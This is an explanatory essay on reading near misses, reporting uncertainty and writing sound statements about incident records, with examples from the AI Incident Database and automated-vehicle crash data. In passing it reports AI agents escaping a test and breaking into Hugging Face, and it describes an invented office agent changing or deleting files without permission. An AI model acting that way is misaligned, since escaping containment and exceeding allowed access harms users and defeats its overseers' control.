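The worst event on record can also seem like the worst one possible. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that people managing property on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they thought they should worry about.

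Near misses can make people feel safer. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations fail to learn from near misses because managers judge them as successes. To test how this affects decisions, they gave all participants in one experiment data on past failures but told only some about near misses. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) continued this work with situations such as an approaching hurricane. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Schneier (2015) repeats their conclusion that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and then take greater risks.

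The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* explains that people can see the same event as "resilient", because good work prevented the accident, or "vulnerable", because luck did. The false murder tip in Philadelphia could support either reading. Saying only that the tip never reached the police suggests that the system worked. Adding that this was only because it ended up as spam makes clear that nobody had planned what stopped it. Whoever reports a near miss should therefore say what prevented the harm and whether it would work again.

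Managers can also influence whether staff recognise near misses. A study of problems on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 found that the agency recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Other things at NASA also changed over those two decades, so the leaders' emphasis on safety may not explain the whole difference.

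### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Scientists and journalists often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. People who saw the uncertainty expressed in numbers became less confident in the figure, as they should, but did not lose trust in its source, according to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, describe a growing body of research with similar findings, although three of the 2021 researchers also worked on the 2020 study.

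In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns that people may feel misled when they read rough estimates presented as absolutes.

This is a good argument for giving a range, such as "between 2 and 4 million". It is a weaker argument for a vague warning that figures may be uncertain, because that doesn't tell readers whether the error could be 5 percent or a factor of ten. The range has to be wide enough. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set limits they are 98 percent sure of, the true value falls outside those limits 20 to 50 percent of the time. A writer should explain where a range came from, and readers should assume that one based on judgment is too narrow.

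### What a sound statement contains

A sound statement about an incident record has seven parts. The example uses the earlier comparison of crash rates for automated vehicles in the United States.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The event counted | Crashes with an injury or property damage, whoever was at fault |
| The source | Companies' reports under the federal crash-reporting order |
| The period | 2025, compared with 2024 |
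| The exposure | About 187 million miles, compared with 57 million |
| The likely direction of bias | A new minimum for minor crashes from June 2025 makes the later rate look lower |
| The range | 4.4 to 7.5 reports per million miles, compared with about 9.4 |
| What would change the conclusion | Mileage figures from the companies, or an injury rate that did not fall |

All of this fits into a short paragraph:

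Companies reported between 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles driven by automated vehicles on American roads in 2025, down from about 9.4 in 2024. The range is wide because the mileage is an estimate. A change in the reporting rules in June 2025 probably explains part of the drop. Comparing only crashes with injuries would show whether the rest of the drop is real.

The paragraph starts with the range so that readers don't fix on a single number. It leaves out the raw counts, which nearly doubled, because the increase mainly reflects the cars driving further.

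### Rewriting a headline

In January 2026 the technology magazine Voice&Data reported that harmful AI incidents "rose sharply" in 2025, when the AI Incident Database recorded 346. Using the same analysis of the entries, by the news site Cybernews, TechRound wrote that recorded harm had "reached a new level". The claim can be rewritten in six steps.

1. **Describe the event.** The database accepts alleged harm and near harm, so "harmful incidents" is too strong. "The AI Incident Database lists 346 incidents of alleged harm or near harm for 2025" is accurate.
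2. **Say what the incidents were.** Of the 346, 179 involved deepfakes. Most deepfake cases involve a person using software to deceive someone, so they are little evidence about software that acts without approval.
3. **Find the comparison.** Voice&Data gives no figure for 2024, so its readers can't check "rose sharply". Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that the database's count for 2025 had already passed the 2024 total by October. This supports "more than in 2024", though it doesn't show how much more.
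4. **Check the dates.** Editors often add older events. One of the 108 entries they added between November 2025 and January 2026 concerned an event from 2020, Atherton reports. A count by date of entry would therefore include incidents from earlier years. A count by date of event would still be missing 2025 incidents that editors had yet to add, which could make the rise look too small.
5. **Look for the exposure.** The article doesn't estimate how much people used AI in either year, so its figures can't show whether AI became more dangerous per use.
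6. **State the bias.** The database misses many incidents, so 346 is probably far below the true number. A change in reporting could have made the rise look larger or smaller than it was.

The result is longer than the original claim, but a reader can rely on it:

The AI Incident Database lists 346 incidents of alleged harm or near harm for 2025, more than for 2024. About half involved deepfakes. The database relies mainly on press reports, so the true number is probably much higher. The increase could come from wider use of AI, more reporting or more dangerous systems. Separating these causes would require figures on AI use and on how often incidents are reported.

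It gives no range for the true number because nobody has measured what share of these incidents the database includes. A one-line version could be "The AI Incident Database lists more incidents for 2025, about half involving deepfakes."

ChatGPT appears in 35 incident entries, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. CIOL's *Why ChatGPT keeps appearing in AI incident data* sensibly connects ChatGPT's count to its wide use. If ChatGPT has more than about 3.2 times as many users as Gemini, it has fewer entries per user than Gemini. Most entries name no system, so even the ranking is uncertain.

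Voice&Data also concludes that safeguards "have struggled to keep pace" with misuse. That may be true, but to test it, we would need to know how many attempts the safeguards stopped.

Percentages can also mislead. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's classification of the same database's entries, the proportion caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Such failures could still have become more common. For example, a fall from 40 percent of 100 entries to 25 percent of 300 would be a rise from 40 failures to 75.

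### Two model statements

Both statements concern an invented agent that does office work. The first describes a record with many mild events.

> In about 40 million runs in 2025, users reported 1,200 cases in which the agent changed or deleted a file without permission. Most of these users recovered the file. Many users won't have noticed or reported such a change, and a random check of the logs suggests there were between 4,000 and 15,000 cases, or 100 to 375 per million runs. No report involved an injury or a loss above $10,000. We don't know how likely users are to report a more serious case, and a full review of the logs could change this assessment.

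Writing "only minor cases" implies that the company would have heard about serious ones. Calling the reports "the tip of the iceberg" implies that the unreported cases are worse, but the log check suggests only that there are more of them.

The second statement describes a record with no severe event. Its upper limit comes from the rule of three, corrected for incomplete recording.

> The agent ran about 2 million times in 2025, and our incident reports and injury claims for that year include no case in which it caused a death or serious injury. If these sources would have included at least half of such cases, the true rate was probably no higher than 3 per million runs, and it may have been far lower. Almost all the runs involved office work, so they provide little evidence about use in hospitals. We would reassess the risk after any confirmed case or major change to the agent.

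The company should describe 3 people seriously hurt per million runs as an upper limit, not an estimate. It should also state the assumption that the sources would include half of such cases, because the limit depends on it. The company doesn't know enough to say that the agent has never seriously hurt anyone.

### A vivid case or a rate

Voice&Data illustrates its fraud figures with the cases of a woman in Florida who reportedly lost $15,000 to a scammer using a copy of her daughter's voice, and a British widow who lost about £500,000 to people posing as the actor Jason Momoa. Readers learn much more about how the scams work from these cases than from the total of 107 deepfake frauds. But the article doesn't give a typical loss, so readers can't tell whether £500,000 is normal or extreme.

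A rate shows how often harm occurs but not how serious it is. "100 unauthorised file changes per million runs" could mean renamed folders or lost dissertations. It usually helps to give a typical case alongside the rate. If the writer chooses the worst case to show how bad the harm can get, a phrase such as "the largest of 107 losses" will stop readers from taking it as normal.

Sometimes one case is enough to act on, because it proves that a failure is possible. AECL told hospitals that its radiation machine could not have caused the burns they were seeing. A single documented overdose would have refuted that, however rare overdoses were. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, other developers running similar tests had good reason to check at once that their own tests were isolated.

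Whether to act after one case also depends on what the remedy costs. Suppose a failure would cause $10 million in damage, and a check that reliably prevents it costs $20,000. The check is worth buying if the chance of another such failure is above 1 in 500. That decision doesn't require a precise rate, only a reason to think the chance is above that threshold. If the check costs $5 million, the chance has to be above 1 in 2, which one case can rarely establish.

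The case has to be documented, including its cause, because a legend can be as vivid as a real event. The conditions that produced the failure also have to exist where the remedy would apply.

One case can't show which of two products is safer, and it can't justify a remedy that carries serious risks of its own. A fatal crash proves that a driverless car can kill someone. But taking all driverless cars off the road would put their passengers in cars with human drivers, who also cause fatal crashes, so that decision requires comparing their rates of fatal crashes.
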